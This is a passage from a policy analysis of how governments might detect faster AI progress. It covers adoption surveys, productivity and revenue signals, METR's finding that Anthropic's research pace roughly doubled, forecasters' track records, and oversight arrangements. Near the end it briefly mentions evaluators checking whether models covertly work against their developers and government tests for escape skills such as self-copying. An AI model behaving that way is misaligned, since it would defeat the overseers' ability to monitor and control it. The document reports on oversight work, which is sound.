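| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Organisations using AI | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
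| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

In the first survey, China is well ahead overall, though American organisations are slightly ahead in fully implementing AI. The second survey shows a tie. In the third, the United States is well ahead per person, but China's population is so much larger that the percentages imply about 150 million Chinese users and 58 million American ones. A state should look at the share of people using AI if it wants productive workers, and at the total number of users if it wants a large home market for its developers.

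Microsoft's figure for China is also especially uncertain. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) says Microsoft's coverage is limited in some places, including parts of China, as well as Russia and Iran. None of the three surveys counts machines. CSIS reports that China had more than two million factory robots operating in 2024, five times as many as the United States. If AI's largest gains come from manufacturing, surveys of office software won't measure China's main strength.

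Anyone who claims that China is winning or losing at adoption therefore needs to define adoption. Microsoft's country comparisons are more useful where its coverage is good. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a news report on Microsoft's figures for the second quarter of 2026, puts AI adoption among working-age people at 40.6% in South Korea, 24.7% in Japan and 18.8% worldwide. The United States ranked only 21st, although its companies make most of the leading models, so being ahead at the frontier isn't enough to put a country ahead in everyday use.

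### Why the early part of the adoption curve fits many futures

New technologies tend to spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few potential users remain. A logistic curve is the usual description:

$$A(t)=\frac{K}{1+e^{-r(t-t_0)}}$$

Here $A(t)$ is the share of firms using the technology at time $t$, $K$ is the ceiling that share approaches, $t_0$ is the date when it reaches half of $K$, and $r$ determines how fast it rises. Long before $t_0$, the formula is almost the same as $K e^{r(t-t_0)}$, which is exponential growth. During that period, a low ceiling with an early midpoint produces almost the same numbers as a high ceiling with a late midpoint.

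A year of Census data is too little to show where the series will level off. The two logistic curves in the table have ceilings of 40% and 95%, yet both pass through the readings for November 2025 and early October 2026.

| Date | Ceiling of 40% | Ceiling of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 17.3% | 17.3% |
| April 2026 | 20.8% | 20.6% |
| October 2026 | 24.6% | 24.6% |
| October 2027 | 31.5% | 34.9% |
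| October 2028 | 35.8% | 46.7% |
| October 2030 | 39.1% | 69.2% |

The curves are never more than 0.3 points apart between the two readings, but they are 30 points apart by 2030. The survey can jump by 1.4 points in two weeks. The actual survey figure rose 2.5 points in the first 22 weeks and 4.8 in the next 24, a slightly sharper acceleration than in either curve. It would be rash to base a strategy on that acceleration, because growth in percentage points speeds up in the early part of every such curve.

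Even a government that knew the ceiling would not know whether it was in a slow world or a fast one. Adoption could reach 95% in a slow world, as it did for email, with AI becoming one more office tool. In a fast world it could stall at 40% because new companies run largely by AI replace the old ones before the old ones adapt. The curve also doesn't account for changes in the technology. A firm that reports using AI in 2028 will be using something very different from what it used in 2025.

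Firms' plans give a little more notice. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that about 9% of American firms at the start of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and the actual rate at the end of June was in line with that. Earlier plans were less reliable. TechInformed describes a study by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis in which firms in late 2023 expected use to grow by more than a quarter over six months, but it grew by 14%. A ministry planning training courses can use six months' notice of adoption, but it can't learn from firms' plans whether the frontier is speeding up.

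### Can the decisive moment come before output moves?

Economists and AI forecasters often judge a technology by its effect on output, usually measured as gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. Under one common definition, an AI takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, which is faster than world output has ever grown. Growth that fast would be the takeoff itself, so a government that waited for it before changing strategy would get no advance warning.

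The argument against relying on output figures is that they may rise too late. The point that matters for strategy is when other states can no longer undo a rival's advantage, or people can no longer regain control of an AI system. New AI abilities lead both to that point and to economic growth, but the abilities involved and the delays may differ. An AI system that costs $5,000 an hour to run is useless for bookkeeping but could be well worth the price to a general planning a cyberattack. Raising national output requires thousands of firms to design products, build factories and get past regulators, whereas one organisation may gain a military or political advantage in a few months. A developer might also keep its best system for its own research, where it would add almost nothing to measured output until very late.

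By 1700 European powers ruled much of the Americas and held ports along the coasts of Africa and Asia, but world economic growth did not clearly pick up until the nineteenth century. Anyone relying on growth figures would have noticed the shift in power about 150 years late. This case shows that conquest can come before faster growth, but one case can't show that AI will follow the same order.

Those who trust output reply that it is hard to fake. A model can do well on benchmarks or in a demonstration and still fail in ordinary use, but a firm that can do the same work with fewer people will undercut its competitors. If AI took over a tenth of all paid hours at negligible cost, output per hour would rise by 11%, which would add about two percentage points a year to productivity growth if spread over five years. If nothing like that appears, either AI can't do the work or something else is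 holding it back. Jeffrey Ding's history of electricity and Arvind Narayanan's speed limit, both described earlier, lead to the same expectation.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether decisive power requires a large part of the economy. Economic output would give no warning if a few data centres were enough to gain such power, through cyberattacks or secret research. But if it takes large numbers of robots, chip factories and weapons, production in those industries has to rise first, and officials could see it. That is a reason to watch orders for industrial robots and chip-making equipment more closely than national totals.

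On either view, a boom would be much more informative than its absence. Suppose a fast world has a 30% chance, and a year of more than 4% growth in output per hour by the end of 2027 is 10% likely in a fast world and 3% likely in a slow one. Such a year would raise the chance of a fast world to 59%, while its absence would lower the chance only to 28%. Commentators who cite ordinary productivity figures as proof that AI is overrated are relying on that small drop.

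### Output and jobs in late 2026

American productivity growth looked ordinary in late 2026. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year before. This growth rate was at the low end of the range for the previous two years.

The clearest economic effect of AI so far comes from building it. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), estimated that data centre construction had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. The effect is small relative to the investment because most of the money goes on imports, which don't count as American output. CSIS suggests a larger effect, calculating that the economy would have grown by only 0.1% in the first half of 2025 without spending on information-processing equipment and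 software. That overstates the spending's contribution if the calculation doesn't subtract the imported chips it paid for.

A construction boom reflects what investors expect of AI. Building a data centre raises GDP even if the models it runs turn out not to be useful. Evidence of results has to come from productivity, and Furman calls the signs of gains there "debatable and not large".

Firms' own reports support his view. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives, and nine in ten saw no effect of AI on employment or productivity over the past three years. The Census Bureau has twice asked firms how AI changed their total employment. In the winter of 2023–24, when about 5% of firms used AI, 94.6% reported no change. Two years later, 95.7% reported no change. Tabarrok points out that the few firms reporting a change split about evenly between more jobs and fewer.

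AI might be expected to affect software first, and the volume of software work has already risen. Microsoft reports that developers uploaded code changes to GitHub 78% more often in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Merged contributions involving AI agents rose 28-fold in ten months. Yet the number of software developers employed in the United States grew by 8.5% in 2025, to a record of about 2.2 million. Microsoft suggests that people want more software as it gets cheaper. A government watching for job losses in this profession, the most exposed to AI, would have seen employment grow while the work itself changed fast.

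National productivity figures would be slow to reveal a moderate change in growth. Suppose annual productivity growth varies by about 1.2 points around its average for ordinary reasons, such as recessions. The average over $n$ years then has a standard error of $1.2/\sqrt{n}$ points. By the usual threshold of two standard errors, a lasting three-point rise in annual growth would be detectable within the first year, while a one-point rise would take almost six years. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over three years, or about half a point a year, which would take around 25 years to detect.

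### Developers' revenue as an earlier sign

Customers pay for AI before its effects reach national statistics. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. By his figures, revenue at the leading developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first months of 2026.

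That looks like an acceleration, but it could appear even if no company's growth rate rose. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. In an invented case, one company earns $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold.

| Year | Slower company | Faster company | Total | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | $1 billion | $11 billion | |
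| 1 | $35 billion | $10 billion | $45 billion | 4.1-fold |
| 2 | $123 billion | $100 billion | $223 billion | 4.9-fold |
| 3 | $429 billion | $1,000 billion | $1,429 billion | 6.4-fold |

Each company grows at a constant rate, but growth in the total speeds up every year because the faster-growing company makes up more of it. Todd therefore asks whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold now that it has little market share left to take. Its revenue tripled in the first quarter of 2026, an annual rate of 81-fold, which no company could sustain for long with a limited supply of chips.

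By Todd's later count, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026. That is less than a tenth of 1% of world output, too little to show up in any national statistic. If their revenue quadrupled each year, it would pass 1% in just under two years. A state that tracks revenue could therefore get about two years' more warning than one that tracks output, if that growth holds and the decisive moment doesn't come even earlier.

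Revenue is also an imperfect sign. Price cuts can hold it down while use soars, and a company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers pays the developer nothing. If a laboratory kept its chips for research, its revenue would flatten at the most dangerous moment. Revenue can soar even in a slow world because a useful product has found customers. Another full year of more than fivefold growth would therefore be useful evidence of a fast world, but far from decisive. If such growth had a 45% chance in a fast world and a 20% chance in a slow one, seeing it would raise the probability of a fast world from 30% to 49%.

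### When the sign is also the goal

An adoption-first state sets out to raise its adoption figures, and usually it can. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) observes that the leading countries, among them the United Arab Emirates, Singapore and Norway, invested early in digital infrastructure, training and the use of AI in government. The Emirates reached 73.3% in the second quarter of 2026, and the newspaper البيان, in *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026), celebrated the country's place ahead of Singapore, Ireland and France and far ahead of the United States. (IT之家 gives 70.1% for the same quarter, but that is Microsoft's figure for the quarter before.)

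A rate of 73.3% shows that the policy achieved its aim, but not that the state was right to choose adoption. The same campaign would have produced much the same rate in a fast world, where the state should perhaps have spent the money on chips and laboratories. Officials with a target to meet also have a motive to count the easiest kind of use, and Microsoft's data includes a civil servant who opens a chatbot once a quarter as a user.

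Better models can raise adoption without any help from policy. Adoption in South Korea rose from 30.7% in the second half of 2025 to 37.1% in the first quarter of 2026, and Microsoft attributes part of the surge across Asia to models that handle local languages better. Rich countries as a group gained 2.8 points over the same period, so at most about 3.6 of South Korea's 6.4 points were specific to South Korea. A government should make this comparison before crediting its programme with a rise in adoption.

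To test its strategy, an adoption-first state would need to measure results that adoption is supposed to bring and that a campaign can't produce directly. It could check whether firms that took the subsidy became more productive than similar firms that didn't, whether they kept paying for AI after the subsidy ended, and whether foreign customers bought what the country makes. These results take years to appear, so the state may have excellent adoption figures for a long time without knowing whether it made the right choice.

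### American firms on Chinese models

The other half of an adoption-first strategy is exports, and China is winning some customers in the United States itself. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs call this a security risk and want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative.

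China's models have spread elsewhere too. According to The Decoder, DeepSeek holds 89% of the market in China, and people in Africa use it two to four times as much as people in other regions. An American lead at the frontier evidently doesn't secure customers even at home. The spread of Chinese models also makes it harder to tell who is ahead in adoption, since, as CSIS notes, part of America's success in adopting AI is the success of Chinese models. Payment data miss much of this use, because a firm that downloads a model and runs it on its own servers may never pay an AI company.

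How much China gains is less clear. Free downloads earn their developers little, and a customer can keep running an old model if relations worsen. China benefits more from habit and standards, because engineers build their tools around a family of models and adopt the next version when it comes out. The chairs warn that removing the models later would take years, which suggests that users do come to depend on them.

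The finding is almost no help in judging how fast the frontier is advancing. A firm that needs a customer-service chatbot will choose the cheapest model that is good enough, whether progress is fast or has stopped. American firms were also buying more of the most capable closed models. The share of Ramp's customers paying Anthropic grew sharply in early 2026, and Anthropic overtook every other provider. If firms gave up frontier models for demanding work as well, that would suggest the extra ability was no longer worth its price, which is more likely when progress is slow. The chairs' examples don't show whether firms have begun to do this.

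## Which indicators gave early warning in 2025 and 2026?

METR's November report that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace surprised people who follow AI for a living. Mowshowitz writes that even METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Yet many of the clues had been public for months, so officials can use this episode to check which signs would have alerted someone with no access to a laboratory, and how early.

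### What an official could have known, and when

In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote that AI progress that year was probably somewhat faster than before, but not much faster. He had thought agents might reach a time horizon of eight hours by then, but GPT-5 had reached little more than two.

In January 2026, METR's larger set of tasks gave a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days for the same period on the old tasks. Part of the apparent speed-up therefore came from changing the tasks. A month later the news had spread beyond specialists, and Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that METR's trend was speeding up and that the latest results had turned excitement into panic.

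The table counts the months from each public sign to METR's report of 5 November 2026.

| Date | What became public | Months before the report |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Horizons doubling every 135 days, against 185 in 2024 | 14.5 |
| 29 January 2026 | METR's revised doubling time of 131 days since 2023 | 9 |
| By 25 February | A horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 |
| 7 April | A jump on Anthropic's internal index with Claude Mythos Preview | 7 |
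| July | OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue passes forecasts for the end of the year | 4 |
| August | Anthropic says AI has sped up its research significantly, but not twofold | 2 to 3 |
| Late September | Anthropic estimates an acceleration of at least 1.5 with Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 |

The first two rows are weaker early warnings than they look. METR measured Anthropic's acceleration against the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and the January trend rests almost entirely on models from before the end of that period, so it describes the pace before Anthropic sped up. The earliest sign from the faster period is the Opus 4.6 result, which came four months after that period began.

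### The jump with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it from the public because of its hacking abilities. On the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, the model scored roughly eight points above Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out two months earlier. At the old pace of about 15.6 points a year, that gain would have taken about six months.

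The estimated increase in pace depended on which model marked the start of the new trend. Anthropic calculated that if it began with Claude Opus 4.5, the pace had risen from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it began one model later, with Opus 4.6, the new pace was 67.4 points a year, more than four times the old one. The lower factor almost exactly matches what METR found seven months later. But in April it was based on three models, and nothing in the public data supported it over the higher one.

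Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos. Opus 4.7 scored only one point above the old trend line, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos. Nine days was far too short to support some readers' conclusion that Mythos had not sped up Anthropic's research, although Anthropic's staff had probably used Mythos internally for a while before it was announced.

Outside estimates put Mythos at about 161 on the public Epoch index, which was on trend. Todd thought the two indices differed because Anthropic's contained more coding and agent tasks. A reader of his article said the outside estimates were Anthropic's own scores converted to Epoch's scale. If so, the two indices were consistent. Mythos was far ahead of Anthropic's earlier models and level with the trend for all developers, as it would be if Anthropic had been behind its rivals and had caught up.

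Anthropic attributed the jump to the work of its human researchers and gave no details.

### Benjamin Todd's reading in the spring

Todd considered four explanations for Mythos's performance. First, it might have been a fluke, or Anthropic catching up. Second, Anthropic might have increased its training compute by an unusual amount that it couldn't repeat with every model. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, so it was perhaps five times as large. Third, AI might have been learning general skills for long tasks, in which case progress on agent benchmarks would keep accelerating. Fourth, AI might have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they progressed three times as fast.

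He thought the first two were the most plausible, mainly because the fourth needed too large an effect. In February, Anthropic's researchers had said Opus 4.6 made them 2.5 times as productive on average. In April, the average for Mythos was 4 times. In another survey, of 18 researchers, one thought Mythos could already replace an entry-level colleague, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on its software tools. Nobody had thought Opus 4.6 could do so.

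Few outsiders took the factor of 4 literally. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what question the staff had answered, how long they had spent on it, and whether Anthropic's leaders believed the result. Greenblatt estimated a factor of 1.6. Todd calculated that this would speed up AI progress by only about 1.2 times, because progress also depends on compute.

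Todd listed five things to watch over the next three months, and two of them gave false reassurance. One was whether Mythos would reach a horizon of about six hours at 80% reliability, as its AECI score implied. In October he wrote that AI had reached three hours in April and that six looked on track for the end of the year, so Mythos had evidently fallen well short. The other was whether the next big releases would be above trend on the Epoch index. In mid-October the best models were still close to the old trend, and Claude Fable 5.2 was the first to clearly depart from it, four days after METR's report.

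The other three were Anthropic's revenue, better estimates of how much AI helps researchers, and the price of renting chips. Revenue stayed strong. The better estimates were the hardest to get, and the fullest one came from METR's report itself. Rental prices had already risen 30% in four months, after years of falling by about 30% a year. The rise could mean that better algorithms had made each chip more valuable, or that customers wanted more chips than factories could supply.

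### What later evidence did to the four explanations

METR found that faster growth in compute didn't cause the acceleration, which counts against Todd's second explanation, at least for the year as a whole. Mythos may still have been an unusually large training run. The explanation that Anthropic was catching up has held up better. The factor was 1.4 for all developers and 1.9 for Anthropic alone, as one would expect if part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up. But a company that was only catching up should slow down once it has caught up, and Anthropic's unreleased models kept to the faster pace.

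Better training of agents probably contributed too. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought argues that some of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than from more research effort (Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*).

The research feedback loop gained the most support as an explanation. METR thought AI became the main cause of progress only after late 2025, so Anthropic's statement that people were behind the gains in Mythos may well have been true in April but out of date by autumn. Anyone watching only the slope would have missed this change, because the pace stayed much the same while its main cause shifted from people to AI.

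Later estimates also change Todd's calculation. By October, staff at Anthropic estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times, while Cotra's separate calculation gave about 10. If the April poll exaggerated by the same proportion, the true figure for Mythos was about 3.3, twice Greenblatt's estimate. Assuming half of progress comes from better algorithms, the formula Cotra uses implies that this would have sped up progress about 1.4 times. That is still well short of the threefold pace needed to explain Mythos, so Todd was probably right about the jump itself, but he underestimated how strong the feedback loop already was.

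Anthropic had made a much more reassuring estimate, that researchers would need to be about 40 times as productive to double the pace of progress. But METR found that progress roughly doubled when staff reported being 12 times as productive. Either causes other than AI contributed much more than METR thought, or Anthropic's estimate was far too high.

### How the forecasters did

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best AI agent would have a 50% time horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. At the time of her prediction, the best agent's horizon was five hours. Horizons had been doubling slightly less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she added a few hours in case the recent pace was faster.

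Seven weeks later, Cotra replaced this forecast with a guess of more than 100 hours. METR had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. She no longer found it plausible that, after ten more months of progress, agents would fail at half of all 24-hour tasks.

Cotra also had a more theoretical reason. People can't usefully divide an hour of debugging among several colleagues, but they can split a month-long project into parts, and most year-long projects are bundles of shorter ones. Agents that reliably finish 80-hour tasks might therefore make steady progress on projects of almost any size, with other agents managing them. She doubted that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project well might itself take two months.

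In November, METR found that the best models could do tasks that take a person about a working week. If that length doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach roughly 50 hours by the end of December. Cotra's first forecast was about half that, and her second was about double. The comparison is rough because METR's newest tasks are more open-ended than those she had in mind, but it suggests that she overcorrected.

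According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's figures imply a speedup of about 1.7 times at Anthropic, the fastest company, which is far above that range. The acceleration across all developers was smaller. If 80% of it was also due to AI, the speedup was 1.32 times, so his forecast may have been nearly right for the industry as a whole.

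*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, scoring 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have predicted progress well.

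| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test, end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
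| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 4% | 5.7% |
| AI solves a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics (over 1,000 AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026 (most forecasters) | None | None |

Todd himself had given the mathematical breakthrough only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He says his early forecasts were wrong because he often predicted a pace halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024. That was reasonable in early 2025, when he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, but the faster trend continued. He also didn't appreciate that a benchmark score rising from 2% to 4% can be as big a step as one rising from 10% to 20%.

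His verdict that almost everyone was too slow needs some qualification. Epoch AI checked forecasts of benchmark scores for the end of 2025 and found that most median forecasts were close to the actual results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where forecasters were 20 percentage points too low. Forecasters were also right about GDP and jobs. Their main errors were about how far AI's technical abilities would advance by 2026, which is what a government choosing a strategy most needs to know.

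### How the *AI 2027* team graded its scenario

*AI 2027* described an especially fast route to superintelligence. Its authors have said that events moved 70% to 90% as quickly as in the scenario, and Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts. Revenue grew faster than it predicted. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

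In mid-August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had shortened only slightly. They had lost some faith in time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon an agent would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred to estimate the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, subtract one (a factor of one means no help), and extrapolate the remainder using its doubling time.

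The method would have given a strong but exaggerated warning if applied to Anthropic's staff polls. The average speedup staff reported rose from 2.5 in February to 4 in April, so the part above one doubled from 1.5 to 3 in two months. Three more doublings by October would have meant researchers working 25 times as fast, about twice what staff then reported. The polls covered research work more broadly than programming, and two readings are too few to establish a trend. But an official who assumed in April that the speedup would stay at 4 would have made a larger proportional error, since the October figure was three times as high.

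Twelve weeks after their August update, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's figures, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of their scenario, which they called "very unexpected". Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50% chance that AI would outperform a company's whole human research staff before 2029. All of them now thought this likely in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

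The two grades are compatible because the first covers many outward events, such as what AI products can do, while the second covers one quantity inside one company. In the original scenario, research speeds up before the outward effects appear. But the second grade could change more easily, because it depends on METR's least certain numbers, the acceleration factor and the share due to AI.

### Which signs led, which confirmed and which stayed silent

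The most useful early signs came from inside Anthropic, which chose to publish them. The AECI jump and the staff polls were available seven months before METR's report. Time horizons also gave a warning in February, but METR's tasks were nearly saturated by then. The best measure available to the public could barely gauge the newest models for about nine months, until Kinniment and colleagues published results on harder tasks on 20 November, two weeks after the report on Anthropic.

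Revenue gave about four months' warning that AI was becoming useful faster than forecasters had expected, but it did not show that AI was speeding up research. The public Epoch index confirmed the acceleration only afterwards. Open-weight models stayed a few months behind the frontier, inference prices kept falling, and productivity growth looked ordinary. None of these three trends would have prompted a government to act.

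*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz 2026) argues that most of those who changed their forecasts after METR's report should have done so months earlier, since the companies had been saying much the same thing. Mowshowitz is right that the main numbers were public, especially after Anthropic's September estimate of at least 1.5. But the public models alone were still consistent with a single jump, so in the summer officials had good reason to investigate but not yet to be convinced.

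### Can one episode validate an indicator?

One success is weak evidence that an indicator works. A good indicator might appear before 90% of real accelerations. A useless one that appears half the time, whatever happens, would still precede 50% of them. A single success therefore favours the indicator being good rather than useless by only 1.8 to 1, and it would take four in a row to exceed 10 to 1. Hindsight makes the problem worse, because anyone who checks ten such useless indicators after an acceleration will find that about five of them "predicted" it.

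Time horizons may also have produced a false alarm. They were already doubling faster in 2025, before the acceleration that METR measured. An official who took that as a sign of AI speeding up its own development would have had an early warning only by coincidence, since METR thinks other causes mattered more even in late 2025.

Nearly everything in the table could have happened in a slow world. Developers could shorten the doubling time for a while by spending more on reinforcement learning. One very large training run could produce a jump like Mythos, a popular coding product could double a company's revenue, and enthusiastic staff could overrate their own productivity. A pace that stayed doubled for a year without faster growth in compute would be less likely in a slow world, but only Anthropic's internal data showed that clearly before November.

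Even this evidence doesn't show how the loop will develop. Davidson thinks METR's finding rules out the strongest versions of the claim that scarce compute stops faster researchers from speeding up progress, but compute could still become the limit later. He now expects fully automated AI research much sooner, but is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating.

Well-informed people also still disagree about the same evidence. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), recorded after METR's report, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, but the two agreed that the gap between their probabilities was not huge and that governments need a plan either way.

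## Can governments see the signs and respond in time?

Governments learn late about changes in the pace of AI because the best evidence is inside companies that keep much of it secret. In the best-documented case of 2026, this delay was about four months. Carrying out a policy in response can then take anywhere from less than a day to seven years, so a state that waits for a sign will start too late on much of what it would build under a frontier-first strategy.

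### How far internal models are ahead of released ones

Developers often use their best models for months before they sell them. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses METR's chart of Anthropic's models to compare the best internal model with the best public one for each day from late February to late September 2026. The internal model was ahead by an average of about 5 points on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. That is almost four months of progress at Anthropic's old pace of 15.6 points a year, or about two months at double that pace. The chart dates each internal model from the day most employees could use it. The team that trained a model presumably had it earlier, so the full gap is probably somewhat larger.

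As with the open-weight lag, the gap grows when progress speeds up, even if the delay stays constant. If the public always gets a model three months after the staff, the public is 3.9 points behind at the old pace and 7.8 points behind at double that pace.

Brinton would let companies use only publicly released models in their own research, so that everyone could test the models speeding up that research. He thinks this would cost the companies little revenue and still let the United States stay ahead of China. But under his rule Anthropic would have had to release Claude Mythos Preview despite its hacking abilities, or do without it in research. Inspectors would also need to see which models a company's staff were running, and with that access they would already know much of what the rule is meant to reveal.

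### What each observer can see

Evaluators working inside the companies see far more than the public does. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team has begun to get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but points out that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI says this first phase focuses on alignment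 and safeguards, so it probably won't show whether AI is speeding up the company's research.

Evaluators also have some protection against having their findings removed without readers knowing. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. METR had a similar right at Anthropic to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material. Readers therefore know that something important is missing, but they still depend on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it in a passage quoted by Brinsa.

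| Observer | Can examine | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Released models, prices, company reports | Internal models and research records |
| METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Scores of unreleased models, training metrics, staff interviews | Did not try the unreleased models, and could not publish most of its best evidence |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected unreleased models, training data, monitoring records | Its assignment is covert behaviour, not the pace of research |
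| US government under the June order | Models that developers volunteer before release | Models that stay inside the company |
| Government testing bodies | Open-weight models, and closed ones that developers share | How much a model speeds up its developer's staff |

### What the June 2026 order offers Washington

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit their most powerful models for testing. Officials were to build classified benchmarks for cyber abilities and use them to decide which models count as "covered frontier models" (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). The director of the National Security Agency makes that decision (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*). A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days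 before releasing the model to other trusted partners. An earlier plan allowed 90 days (Mondaq, *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*).

The order was designed to find dangerous hacking abilities, and it provides little information about the pace of research. The 30 days count back from a release, so they never apply to a model that a developer keeps for its own research. A model could also be unremarkable at hacking but excellent at designing training experiments. The detailed framework may go further than the order, but outsiders can't check. The administration reportedly finished it in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

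PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* compares the new voluntary framework to a compulsory Biden-era requirement that Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. He could not simply make the new framework compulsory. A Just Security analysis concludes that a permit system would need an existing statute or a new law from Congress, and that courts would quickly block one without either.

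Government testers can't fill the gap, because their tests measure what a model can do, not how much faster a company's researchers work with it. CAISI, the American testing centre, concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical risks. AISI, its British counterpart, also tests how well safeguards hold and whether models have skills they would need to escape human control, such as copying themselves to another computer. To measure how much a model speeds up research, testers would need the company's records of experiments, staff and chips.

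In late September, six AI companies also signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has had some effect, since OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling it.

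### Do disclosure laws reach internal models?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers more of what companies do internally than the federal order does. Large frontier developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from their internal use of models. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of those internal risks, by default every three months. But the companies write the assessments themselves, the summaries are confidential, and the law addresses catastrophic risk rather than the pace of research, so a company could comply fully without reporting that its research had doubled in speed.

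Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. As amended, the act closely follows California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

The European Union's AI Act provides one useful early signal, because a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed, or will pass, a threshold of training compute. The notice can come before the model is released. However, the Act mostly regulates models that companies put on the European market, and it exempts research and testing before that point. How far it covers models that a company uses only internally is open to dispute.

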